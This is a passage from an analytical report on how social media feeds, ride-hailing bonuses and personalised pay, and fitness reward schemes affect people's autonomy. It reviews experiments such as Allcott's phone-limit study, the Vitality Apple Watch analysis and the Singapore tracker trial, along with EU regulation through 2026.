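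That is good evidence on endorsement, because people chose limits on their own future behaviour and mostly kept to them. It also partly answers the worry that the planning self is too strict, since people who set limits only because they felt puritanical on the day of the survey could have removed them the next morning.

Participants understood their habits fairly well. They correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, and those given neither treatment underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day. But participants hardly cut down in the weeks before the bonus started, although doing so would have made it easier to earn. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know about habit formation but mostly ignore it when using their phones.

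The best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This figure comes from the model and is roughly twice the effect the experiment measured directly. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by about 24 minutes a day. The long-run effect is larger because lower use shrinks the habit stock, which lowers use further. With the estimated ρ, and with each extra unit of stock raising use by about 1.15 units, the long-run effect is 1/(1 − 1.15 × 0.30/0.70) times the immediate one, or nearly double. That gives 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153 minutes.

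If this reasoning were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly, as Allcott and colleagues point out. People may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. On the other hand, the researchers assumed that the limits removed all temptation, and most of their alternative assumptions give figures above 31%. The 16% seems safer to rely on, with 31% as a reasonable guess about the long run.

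Other reasons for caution are that the experiment took place early in the pandemic, on volunteers, and that the researchers walked them through setting limits. The six apps also included web browsers, which people use for much besides social media. The limits reduced time on the six apps, but about half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

Participants also varied widely around the average. At the start, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. In a model that allowed for differences between people, removing temptation cut daily use by less than 10 minutes for 26% of participants and by more than 100 minutes for 13%. The benefits of cutting down were modest. The bonus raised a combined measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and neither treatment clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.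 The researchers put the loss from temptation at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. For most people, then, the excess use looks more like a nuisance than an addiction in the ordinary sense, though a minority would like to change their behaviour a great deal.

### Changing the ranking

Allcott and colleagues did not alter the feeds, so their results cannot show how much of the unwanted use comes from personalised ranking. The rest could come from messages, boredom or having a phone within reach. Other researchers have studied the ranking itself.

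*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the latest posts from the accounts they followed. The algorithm favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side. When asked what they wanted to see, users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had selected. Anger and hostility fell when the researchers ranked posts by these stated preferences instead, but people may also have seen more posts that agreed with them. That is a drawback for anyone who thinks citizens should encounter opposing views.

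In the United States, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. They report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

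The fall in time spent passes the change test because researchers assigned the feeds at random. It is harder to say whether users were better off. A chronological feed may hook people less, or it may just be duller, and Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows why time spent cannot distinguish the two.

A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests why switching off a ranking algorithm may reveal little about its influence. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they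 kept following them after the ranking was switched off. Neither switch significantly affected party identification or hostility towards the other side.

This asymmetry affects how to interpret null results. Most people in an experiment that turns off ranking have already used a ranked feed for years. If the feed has shaped which accounts they follow, a few months without it will not undo that, and the experiment will understate the feed's effect on them. The asymmetry also fits the regress problem, because the algorithm may be part of the reason a user now wants to read those accounts.

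Smaller changes to a feed can also have effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Seeing fewer such posts made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. These short-term effects on feelings don't establish that feeds have changed what people value.

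### Feeds as a source of self-knowledge

Brown considers what feeds might add to autonomy as well as what they take away. He starts from Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires. In Brown's view, a person can be herself only if she acts on desires she endorses and understands herself well enough to know which desires those are.

Brown argues that feeds frustrate the first requirement because they learn from behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people want to want. He borrows the economist Amartya Sen's point that an observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Brown says that feeds work against people's second-order desires "by design", though in this report's terms the harm is closer to a default.

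Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. Hao notices that his feed contains many posts aimed at LGBTQ+ people, concludes that his online behaviour must resemble theirs, and begins to explore a side of himself that had faded. The BBC journalist Ellie House similarly realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic".

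The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about one's own mind in this way. He argues that algorithms generalise from groups, and that people who accept such a generalisation about their own desires stop making up their own minds. Brown replies that Hao and House did make up their own minds, since the recommendations raised a question that they answered themselves. This reply seems right, because taking a suggestion as a reason to think is quite different from docility. Friends and relatives help people understand themselves in much the same way.

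More seriously, users do not know why their feeds show them particular content. Brown gives the example of Farah, a progressive Muslim woman from a conservative family. Her feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women, and she concludes that she still behaves like one. This annoys her, so she spends more time with progressive friends and limits contact with her relatives. But the platform may have chosen the content because of her neighbourhood, in which case she has changed her social life because of a false belief about herself.

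Brown therefore wants feeds that explain their recommendations and give users more control over them. He acknowledges that control could hinder discovery, since House would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist. He suggests that a platform could tell users which groups their behaviour resembles and ask whether they want more content of that kind.

Brown's case for self-understanding rests on one real person and some invented ones, so it shows what can happen but not how often. It also faces the regress problem, since the feed may have produced an interest that a user thinks she has discovered in herself. Brown accepts that people construct some of their desires as they go along, but the user still needs to know how the feed influenced her, so his demand for explanations is more important than he suggests.

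### The law at the end of 2026

European regulators have begun to treat feed design as a legal matter. In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published preliminary findings that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission found that endlessly "rewarding" users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". That is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues mean by system 1. TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of the worldwide turnover of its owner, ByteDance.

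In July the Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram too. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the Commission told TikTok in November to change its main feed because the algorithm risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful material.

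TikTok called the February findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of the platform and said it would challenge them by every available means. It called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can contest, so they do not establish that it broke the law.

The Commission has also proposed the Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, which would require services to let adults switch off features that encourage compulsive use. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Digital Fairness Act* that the duty would cover features designed to have this effect and those that could reasonably be expected to have it. A company therefore could not avoid the duty by saying that the compulsion was a side effect. 张 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, a Chinese newspaper report on the draft, gives the examples of autoplay, rewards for using an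 app many days in a row, and notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. The draft also covers chatbots that simulate a relationship to keep people talking.

A less conspicuous clause in the proposal could matter as much. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". European consumer law protects such decisions from unfair influence, so the clause makes explicit that the protection covers a user's time as well as her money. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

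None of these rules are in force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and that the rules would not apply until twelve months after the act enters into force.

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much to users. The research partly supports her. Only 5% of the participants in *Digital Addiction* used an app to limit their phone use before the experiment, although many made good use of limits once researchers had helped to set them up. Brown likewise cites findings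 that many people see little value in the controls that platforms already offer. A right to switch off autoplay will probably help most if the setting is easy to find and the app asks people about it directly. Switching it off by default would reach more people, but it would impose a choice on those who are happy with their feeds.

In the United States, courts have moved faster than legislators. A 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M. sued Meta and Google in Los Angeles, alleging that their platforms' design had addicted her since childhood. The court heard that as a teenager she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media, and she testified that filters and recommended content had made her anxious about her appearance. Her lawyers presented a 2015 Meta document about internal discussions of using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to retain them. If the lawyers are reading it correctly,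 at least some of the effect was intended.

张 reports that in March 2026 the court found Meta and Google liable and awarded $6 million. The verdict concerns one very heavy user, so it does not show how feeds affect people in general, but it gives companies a financial reason to reconsider their designs. Four states, including California and Colorado, are also seeking $1.4 trillion from Meta. They accuse it of deliberately making Facebook and Instagram addictive to minors and hiding the effects on their mental health.

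## Ride-hailing and delivery apps that reward drivers for accepting work

Ride-hailing and delivery companies pay people to do what the companies want, which social media companies rarely do. In most countries, Uber, Lyft, Deliveroo and similar companies treat their drivers and couriers as self-employed and let them log off or refuse jobs. To get jobs done anyway, the companies deliberately reward compliance by offering money, status and better work to those who accept.

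### How the rewards work

The app shows a driver each job offer for a few seconds, typically with the pay and some route information, and passes it to another driver if the first does not accept. That leaves little time to work out whether the job is worth doing, given the fuel and the drive back.

The companies add several incentives to the pay for each trip. Surge pricing raises fares where passengers outnumber free drivers, which draws drivers there. Status schemes such as Uber Pro give perks to drivers in higher tiers, which in many cities require them to accept most offers and seldom cancel. Deliveroo's Italian system cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when ill or on strike. A court in Bologna ruled this unlawful in 2020, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), which covers research by the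 campaign group Human Rights Watch.

Trip bonuses pay a lump sum to drivers who complete a set number of trips before a deadline. In *The House Always Wins*, the law professor Veena Dubal describes an Uber driver, Domingo, who was one trip short of the 96 he needed for a $100 bonus. *How Behavioral Scientists Help Gamify the Driver Rideshare Experience*, a post on the drivers' trade blog The Rideshare Guy, warns that progress bars and streaks can keep people driving when they would do better to log off.

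A bonus can strongly influence whether a driver accepts a trip. In a hypothetical case, a driver will get $60 if she completes 30 trips by Sunday night. The app offers her a trip that pays $7 but would cost her $10 in fuel, wear and time, so she would refuse it without the bonus. If she has done 29 trips and has time for only one more, refusing means losing the $60 as well as the $7 fare. If she has done five trips and has most of the week left, she can easily make up the trip later, so refusing might lower her chance of the bonus by, say, 2 percentage points.

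| | 5 trips done, most of the week left | 29 trips done, time for one more |
|---|---|---|
| Fare minus her costs | −$3 | −$3 |
| Effect of accepting on her expected bonus | +$1.20 | +$60 |
| Net gain from accepting | −$1.80 | +$57 |

The $60 bonus averages $2 a trip over the 30 trips needed to earn it, but it adds almost nothing to the value of some trips and $60 to the value of another. The pressure to accept a trip depends more on how little spare time the driver has than on how many trips she has done. If she had time for only 25 more trips after the fifth, missing any one of them would lose her the whole $60.

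Whether or not such payments weaken a driver's own motivation, they do not obviously reduce her autonomy. Sales staff have long worked to monthly targets, and she may be happy to have an extra $60 on Sunday night. She knows the rules and can still say no. But the company that sets the target also decides who gets the next trip, and it can estimate from her past record how many trips she would have made anyway. It could set the target just above that number. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they do this.

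Drivers who refuse work can also lose more than a bonus. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they had accepted rides they thought unsafe, because turning them down could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Other drivers suspect penalties that no company has announced. One driver quoted in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) said that when offers stop coming, a driver starts to wonder, "is it because I just rejected two just now?" and accepts the next job whether it suits them or not. A threat to someone's livelihood is much closer to coercion than a bonus is, even when the threat may not be real.

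These rewards differ in how personal they are. A surge normally applies to everyone in the area. Tier rules are the same for all drivers in a city, but each driver's tier depends on their record. Bonuses are more individual. Dubal reports that the offers changed from week to week and that in some weeks Domingo's friends got offers and he did not. The companies have not made public what they use to decide who gets which bonus.

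### Why drivers feel in control

The management professor Lindsey Cameron studied why people keep doing work that offers so little protection, and why many of them like it. Her research on ride-hailing took seven years, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Micro-Choices and Games Motivate Gig Workers*. She interviewed 100 drivers and followed them over three years, she writes in Wharton's *When Your Boss is a Computer Program*. She also drove part-time. In three years of driving, she never spoke to an Uber employee, she says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithmic Management Is Changing Gig Work*.

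Cameron's explanation starts with how the app divides up the work. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is algorithmic management too controlling*, she explains that a driver might complete a dozen rides in a typical shift but interact with the software more than a hundred times. The driver decides whether to take a ride, follow the suggested route or chat, and how to rate the passenger. The company limits these choices, so a driver can turn down a fare but cannot negotiate it. Cameron calls the choices "small but real" and argues that with each one the company gains the driver's consent, by which she means enthusiastic compliance with its rules.

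In the 1970s the sociologist Michael Burawoy found that factory machine operators made a game of beating their production quotas, and so worked hard without being forced to. Cameron thinks that apps produce consent in a similar way, but through frequent choices. In *Remanufacturing Consent*, a summary of the project, she calls this consent "more pervasive, but also more fragile".

She found that drivers use two opposite sets of tactics. Those who use engagement tactics follow the app's suggestions closely and hope to benefit. Those who use deviance tactics try to manipulate the app by switching it on and off, faking their location, or declining one ride after another to push up the surge price. One driver in a college town told her that on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving, when students were leaving for the airport, he parked in front of the dormitories and kept pressing "decline" until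 the app offered him $160 for a trip that usually paid $40.

He had beaten the system, but he was also logged in at the busiest time of the year, and he took a student to the airport. Cameron's central point is that even drivers who break the rules end up serving the company. Both sets of tactics make drivers feel skilful, because the result seems to depend on their decisions, and both keep drivers online, which is one of the company's main aims.

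The interviews are good evidence of how drivers feel but much weaker evidence of whether the tactics work. A driver will remember the $160 trip better than the evenings when he declined everything and earned nothing, and Cameron did not test whether drivers who felt skilled earned more. People who hate the work also tend to leave it, so any study of current drivers will over-represent contented ones. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* adds that her account implicitly assumes all drivers have equal access to the deviance tactics. A driver who needs tonight's earnings for tomorrow's rent can hardly decline ten rides in a row.

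A related study by Cameron, described by Knowledge at Wharton, suggests that not all drivers feel skilled. It drew on interviews with 63 drivers over five years. Some played what she called a relational game, looking after passengers and enjoying the good ratings that followed. They saw the app as a helpful colleague. Others played an efficiency game, trying to earn as much as possible with as little contact as possible. The app gave them no accurate way to track their progress, many distrusted it, and they could not see themselves as "skillful or successful in the work". Drivers may therefore feel in control partly because the app keeps showing them signs that they are doing well.

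Cameron calls ride-hailing a "good bad job". She did not enjoy driving, but many of her interviewees did, and some earned more than they had at Walmart or a petrol station. She accepts that they like the work, but points out that they may earn less than the minimum wage and have poor insurance cover while waiting for a ride. This seems right, because their endorsement is sincere but they have few alternatives, which on Raz's account limits their autonomy. Drivers can also like the job without endorsing the pay system, and they can hardly endorse it if they do not know how it works.

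### Personalised pay

Uber originally paid its British drivers by time and distance and kept a fixed commission, at first 20% and later 25%, so drivers could check the calculation. In 2023 the company introduced dynamic pricing, under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary independently. Both depend on the place, the time, the chance that somebody will cancel and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

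Dubal (2023), in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, argues that such systems allow companies to pay people different amounts for the same work. A company could offer each worker "as little as the system determines that they may be willing to accept" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination in the Gig Economy*). The economist Kala (2025) compares this to a shop that charges each customer the most they would pay. Suppose one courier accepts almost any delivery over $6 and another refuses everything below $9. A platform that had inferred this from their records could offer the first courier $6 and the second $9 for the same delivery. The first courier's readiness to accept might raise her status tier while lowering her pay.

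Dubal argues that people who do the same work should get the same pay, and that workers who cannot predict what they will earn in an hour are in effect gambling each time they log in. Fordham Law News cites Dubal's view that paying workers this way is legal in the United States as long as it does not violate minimum wage or discrimination laws.

Proof that companies do this is harder to find. WFDD (2023), an American public radio station, reported on two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room. The apps showed them nearly identical jobs but offered one brother slightly more. This is suggestive, but a random price test could also explain a difference between two phones on one evening. Calacci and colleagues (2025) note in *FairFare* that Uber acknowledges on its website that it may test pricing in ways it does not describe. They collected data on 76,625 American rides and found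 that customers paid $24.71 on average, of which drivers received $13.60 before tips. Fees account for part of the gap. These averages do not show whether two drivers would have been paid the same for one trip.

Uber denies that it sets a driver's fare according to who the driver is. But its chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour. He may have meant mainly that Uber chooses which trips to show each driver, for instance by offering airport runs to drivers who like them. That would also affect drivers' incomes, because someone who is never shown the good trips will earn less even if each trip pays the same whoever takes it.

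The largest independent study is by Binns and colleagues at Oxford. European and British law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, and 258 British Uber drivers did so through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit group. The files covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, so the researchers could compare pay before and after dynamic pricing:

- Counting time spent waiting for jobs, average hourly pay after inflation fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Neither figure deducts drivers' own costs, such as fuel.
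- Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.
- Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. On some trips it exceeded 50%, and on others Uber made a loss.

Uber had said that its share of fares was stable when averaged over a week. The study partly supports this, because the mean share stayed at 25%. But Uber took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips. If it kept £2 of a £10 fare and £16 of a £40 fare (invented figures), its average rate would be 30%, but it would keep 36% of the total. This helps to explain how Uber's revenue per hour of driving, after paying the driver, could rise by 38% while its average rate stayed the same.

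Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from other changes, such as the arrival of many new drivers. Their volunteers may also have had more trouble with Uber than most of its 100,000 British drivers. Their conclusion that drivers' accumulated knowledge of what a trip should pay had lost much of its value also looks too strong. They based it on statistical models trained to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 variables, such as its length and time of day. A model trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 trips, but one trained on 2019 trips accounted for about 83% of the variation in pay in 2024, so oddities in the data may explain part of the failure.

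A model trained on 2023 trips did even better on those of 2024, at 89%. If those variables mainly describe the trip and not the driver, Uber is unlikely to pay drivers very different amounts for the same trip, though smaller differences could still add up over a year. The study also found that drivers whose pay held up accepted slightly more of their offers than those whose pay fell. That does not fit the idea that Uber pays compliant drivers less, though drivers who get better offers will naturally accept more of them. There is strong evidence that pay became more opaque, and good reason to think that bonuses vary from driver to driver. Uber may also pay drivers different amounts for identical trips, but this has not been proven.

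Some companies have changed their terms in response to complaints. In February 2024, Lyft began guaranteeing drivers a minimum share of what passengers pay and showing them more about their earnings on each ride (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026, *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*). A Colorado law requires platforms to disclose the fare, distance and direction before a driver accepts.

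### The value of flexible hours

The companies' best argument, which economic research supports, is that drivers choose their own hours. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) used Uber's hourly records to estimate the lowest pay each driver would accept at different times, and counted earnings above that minimum as the driver's gain. It estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much as they would have under less flexible arrangements, because they could move their work to times that suited them. A parent whose child falls ill on Tuesday, for example, can drive on Thursday instead. Two of the authors had worked for Uber, and the data predate the newer pay systems, but the basic finding is plausible and fits what Cameron's drivers told her.

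Flexible hours are an important kind of autonomy, and someone choosing between a regular shift and an app may reasonably pick the app. But a company could offer flexible hours without the rest of the system. It could, for example, let people log in whenever they liked and still publish its pay formula. The bonuses also reduce some of the flexibility. If a driver has completed 29 of the 30 trips she needs for a $60 bonus, spending Sunday evening with her family means losing the $60. Paying her an extra $2 for every trip instead would cost the company the same if she reached 30, and she would lose only $2 of the extra pay by refusing a trip.

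### The Platform Work Directive

In October 2024 the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, which sets minimum rules that each member state must write into its own law. No government voted against it and only Germany abstained, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026). Under the directive's best-known rule, a worker is presumed to be an employee if the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

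The rules on automated management affect autonomy more directly. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. Article 9 of the directive requires platforms to give the main factors in those decisions, including how a person's own data or behaviour affects the result. If regulators enforce this, drivers could learn how far their pay and bonuses are personalised. Only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers can also contest other significant decisions and ask a person to review them. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and they may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

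Human review matters because the software makes mistakes. One of Cameron's interviewees lost access to the app for three days because the system had confused him with another driver, and as a result he could not pay a utility bill. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared.

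The directive does much less about rewards, and does not prohibit trip bonuses, status tiers or personalised pay. It does forbid platforms to use automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers, but that clause protects only those who count as employees, and courts have yet to decide whether a $60 bonus on the thirtieth trip would count as undue pressure. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* argues that under American law Uber and Lyft could go on using personalised pay to steer drivers even if they employed them. It considers whether a ban should cover all digital bonuses or allow those that a company offers consistently to everyone. Allowing consistent bonuses seems better, since drivers would keep the extra income and have no reason to suspect that a colleague got a better deal.

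Only four EU countries, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, had fully implemented the directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the requirements. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) notes that Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had urged the government to produce one. Trade unions fear that some countries will use the new law to weaken existing protections, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska,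 2026).

The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, but that usually takes years. Meanwhile, drivers can rely on the general data protection law, which already restricts fully automated decisions with serious consequences. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million under this law for deactivating drivers without properly informing them or providing adequate human review. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022. Uber said it would appeal, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

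## Fitness and insurance schemes that pay people to meet targets

A driver who takes a trip that loses money to earn a bonus is serving the company's goal, but people who join a scheme that pays them to exercise usually want to be fitter anyway. The payment might therefore help them do what they would endorse on reflection, as a training partner might.

### How Vitality works

The South African insurer Discovery founded Vitality, one of the largest such schemes, in 1997 and runs it alongside its insurance in several countries. *Incentives and physical activity* (Hafner, Pollard and van Stolk, 2018), a RAND Europe study, describes the rules at the time. Members let a phone, tracker or gym report their activity to the company, which converted it into points. In Britain, a day with 7,000 steps earned 3 points, 10,000 steps earned 5 and 12,500 steps earned 8. Members there all had the same weekly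 target of 12 points, and meeting it earned a reward such as a coffee or a cinema ticket. In the United States and South Africa, each member had a personal target, which rose when they kept meeting it.

Members with an iPhone could also buy an Apple Watch for £29 up front. For the next two years, their monthly payments depended on their points:

| Points in the month | Payment that month |
|---|---|
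| 0–39 | £12.50 |
| 40–79 | £10 |
| 80–119 | £7.50 |
| 120–159 | £5 |
| 160 or more | £0 |

The coffee is a gain, whereas the watch payment is a loss that members avoid by exercising. People often try harder to avoid a loss than to get a gain of the same size. Hafner and colleagues cite a trial with 281 employees in which payments that people stood to lose helped them reach 7,000 steps a day more often, while ordinary rewards and a lottery had no clear effect.

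The free month was harder to earn than it looks. A member who walked 10,000 steps every day of a 31-day month would have 155 points and still pay £5. The thresholds in the table also put pressure on members, much as trip bonuses do on drivers. On the last day of the month, a member with 152 points could save £5 by walking 12,500 steps, but one with 120 points would save nothing however far she walked.

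### The Apple Watch study

Hafner and colleagues analysed the records of 422,643 members who took part in the weekly rewards, 91,000 of whom also took the watch. Those who took it recorded activity on about 4.8 more days a month, a 34% increase. The researchers compared each member's activity before and after taking the watch, so lasting differences between people, such as how much they enjoy running, cannot explain the rise.

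The study's main weakness is that members chose whether and when to order the watch. Someone who has just decided to get fit may order one for that reason, and might have exercised more even without it. The statistical model allowed for changes in people's lives from one quarter to the next, but that is a poor substitute for assigning the watch at random. The study also left out anyone who had since quit Vitality, and the scheme may have worked worst for those people.

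An Apple Watch may also record activity that a phone left on a desk would miss. To check this, Hafner and colleagues separately analysed people who had already recorded exercise by heart rate and so presumably owned a decent tracker. In Britain, this group's active days rose by about 11%, against 28% for all members. The researchers expected a smaller rise in this group because its members were more active to begin with. But the British group was only slightly more active (13.5 active days a month against 13.2), so better recording probably accounts for much of the headline figure. Gym visits, which the gym confirms, rose by 8% to 10.5% among people who had used a gym before. A real increase of around 10% is more plausible than one of 34%, though self-selection could have inflated even the smaller figure.

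Those who stood to gain most were the least likely to join. Among British members who were obese and in the least active quarter, 6% took the watch, compared with 25% overall. Those who took it more than doubled their recorded active days. However, people chosen for unusually low activity tend to record more later even without an incentive, and some may have recorded little of their earlier activity because they rarely used a tracker.

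Discovery commissioned the study and supplied the data. A follow-up on British members, *The Vitality Active Rewards with Apple Watch Benefit* (Romanelli, Parkinson and colleagues, 2023), found 40% more active days with a first watch, 13% with a second and 11% with a third. The first increase seemed to last after the two years of payments ended. But the follow-up also has the self-selection problem, and members presumably kept the watch and could still earn the weekly rewards.

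### The Singapore trial

Random assignment avoids these problems. *Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity* (Finkelstein et al., 2016) randomly divided 800 employees of 13 organisations in Singapore into four groups. One group received nothing, and another received a Fitbit Zip, a simple activity tracker. Participants in the other two groups received the Fitbit and earned money based on their weekly steps, for charity in one group and for themselves in the other. The payments lasted six months, and the researchers measured everyone again six months after they ended.

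*The influence of a consumer-wearable activity tracker on sedentary time*, a later analysis of the same trial, describes how participants in all groups wore a sealed motion sensor for a week at a time. The researchers used this sensor, rather than the Fitbit, to measure activity. The table shows how many more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity each group did per week than the group that received nothing, with 95% confidence intervals.

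| Group | At 6 months, as payments ended | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker only | 16 (−2 to 35) | 37 (19 to 56) |
| Tracker and charity payments | 21 (2 to 39) | 32 (12 to 51) |
| Tracker and cash | 29 (10 to 47) | 15 (−5 to 34) |

At six months the cash group was the most active, although neither it nor the charity group was significantly more active than the group with only a tracker. Six months later, after the payments had ended, the cash group was doing 23 minutes less activity a week than the tracker-only group (interval 4 to 42). If the effect of the money had only worn off, the two groups should have been about equally active. It looks as if payment had displaced some of people's own reasons for exercising. The charity group, whose payments had also ended, did not show a similar drop.

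This is one of several comparisons in a single trial, so the result could be partly due to chance. The cash group was also no less active at the end than the people who had received nothing. Judged by activity after the payments stopped, the scheme did not leave people worse off than if they had never joined, but a tracker alone might have served them better. No group improved in weight, blood pressure or any other health measure.

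### What lasts after the payments end

In most other studies, the effect of payment just fades after the payments end. In *Effect of Different Financial Incentive Structures on Promoting Physical Activity Among Adults* (2019), researchers raised the amount that users of an online platform earned for 10,000 steps from 10 cents to $2 for two weeks. The extra walking disappeared within about two weeks of the higher payments ending. In *Boosting Physical Activity Among Individuals With Low Engagement Through Double-Point Incentives* (2025), a week of double points made 3,835 inactive users of a health app more active, but half of them relapsed within three weeks. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which only 4 of 18 studies showed a benefit after incentives ended. *Enhancing Weight Loss Programs* (2026), another meta-analysis, found a small effect on weight loss while people received money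 and none afterwards, though few studies had followed people that long.

In some cases, though, people stay more active after rewards end or shrink. In one experiment covered by *The impact of financial incentives on physical activity for employees* (2024), paying people $10 per gym visit for eight weeks raised the share who still went regularly afterwards by 3.6 percentage points among people who had not been gym members and 9.3 points among members. *Reduction of Financial Health Incentives and Changes in Physical Activity* (2023) examined an app that cut its rewards by 90% after paying users for more than a year. Users had gained about 900 steps a day at first, and they lost only 100 to 300 of those in the eight weeks after the cut. The paper suggests that they had formed a habit, which fits the habit model used for social media. But the rewards had not stopped altogether, and eight weeks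 is a short time.

The BE ACTIVE trial followed people for longer. It gave trackers to more than 1,000 adults at high risk of heart disease, who chose their own targets. Medical Laboratory Observer's *Short-term incentives for exercise can lead to sustained increases in activity* lists the options as 33%, 40% or 50% more steps, or any increase above 1,500 a day. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to receive game-like rewards, money or both for a year. Neuroscience News' *Daily Exercise Incentives Lead to Sustained Activity Increase* reports that at the end of the year, people given game-like rewards were walking 538 more steps a day than the control group, those given money 492 more, and those given both 868 more. Six months later, only the group given both was clearly ahead, by 576 steps.

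So a year of payment is not enough to make the effect last. By then, the control group was also walking about 1,200 more steps a day than at the start, though its members had only a tracker and a target they had picked themselves. People who volunteered for the trial may have been about to walk more anyway. Still, the rewards seem to have added less to their walking than whatever was already motivating them.

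### The undermining effect

The cash group in Singapore may have experienced what psychologists call the undermining effect, a fall in people's own interest in an activity after they have been rewarded for it. Edward Deci first reported it in 1971. In a typical experiment, people work on an enjoyable puzzle and some of them are paid for it. The experimenter then leaves them alone with the puzzle and other things to do, and secretly times how long they carry on with the puzzle. Those who were paid tend to stop sooner.

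Deci explains this in terms of autonomy. If people feel that a reward is controlling them, they come to see the activity as something they do for somebody else. A reward that mainly shows them they are good at the activity can have the opposite effect.

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on the task by 0.40 standard deviations when given for taking part, 0.36 for finishing and 0.28 for doing well. A fall of 0.40 means that the average rewarded person would carry on for less time than about two-thirds of unrewarded people. Rewards had a smaller effect on how interesting people said the task was, lowering their ratings by 0.15 when given for taking part and 0.17 for finishing. Praise, by contrast, increased motivation.

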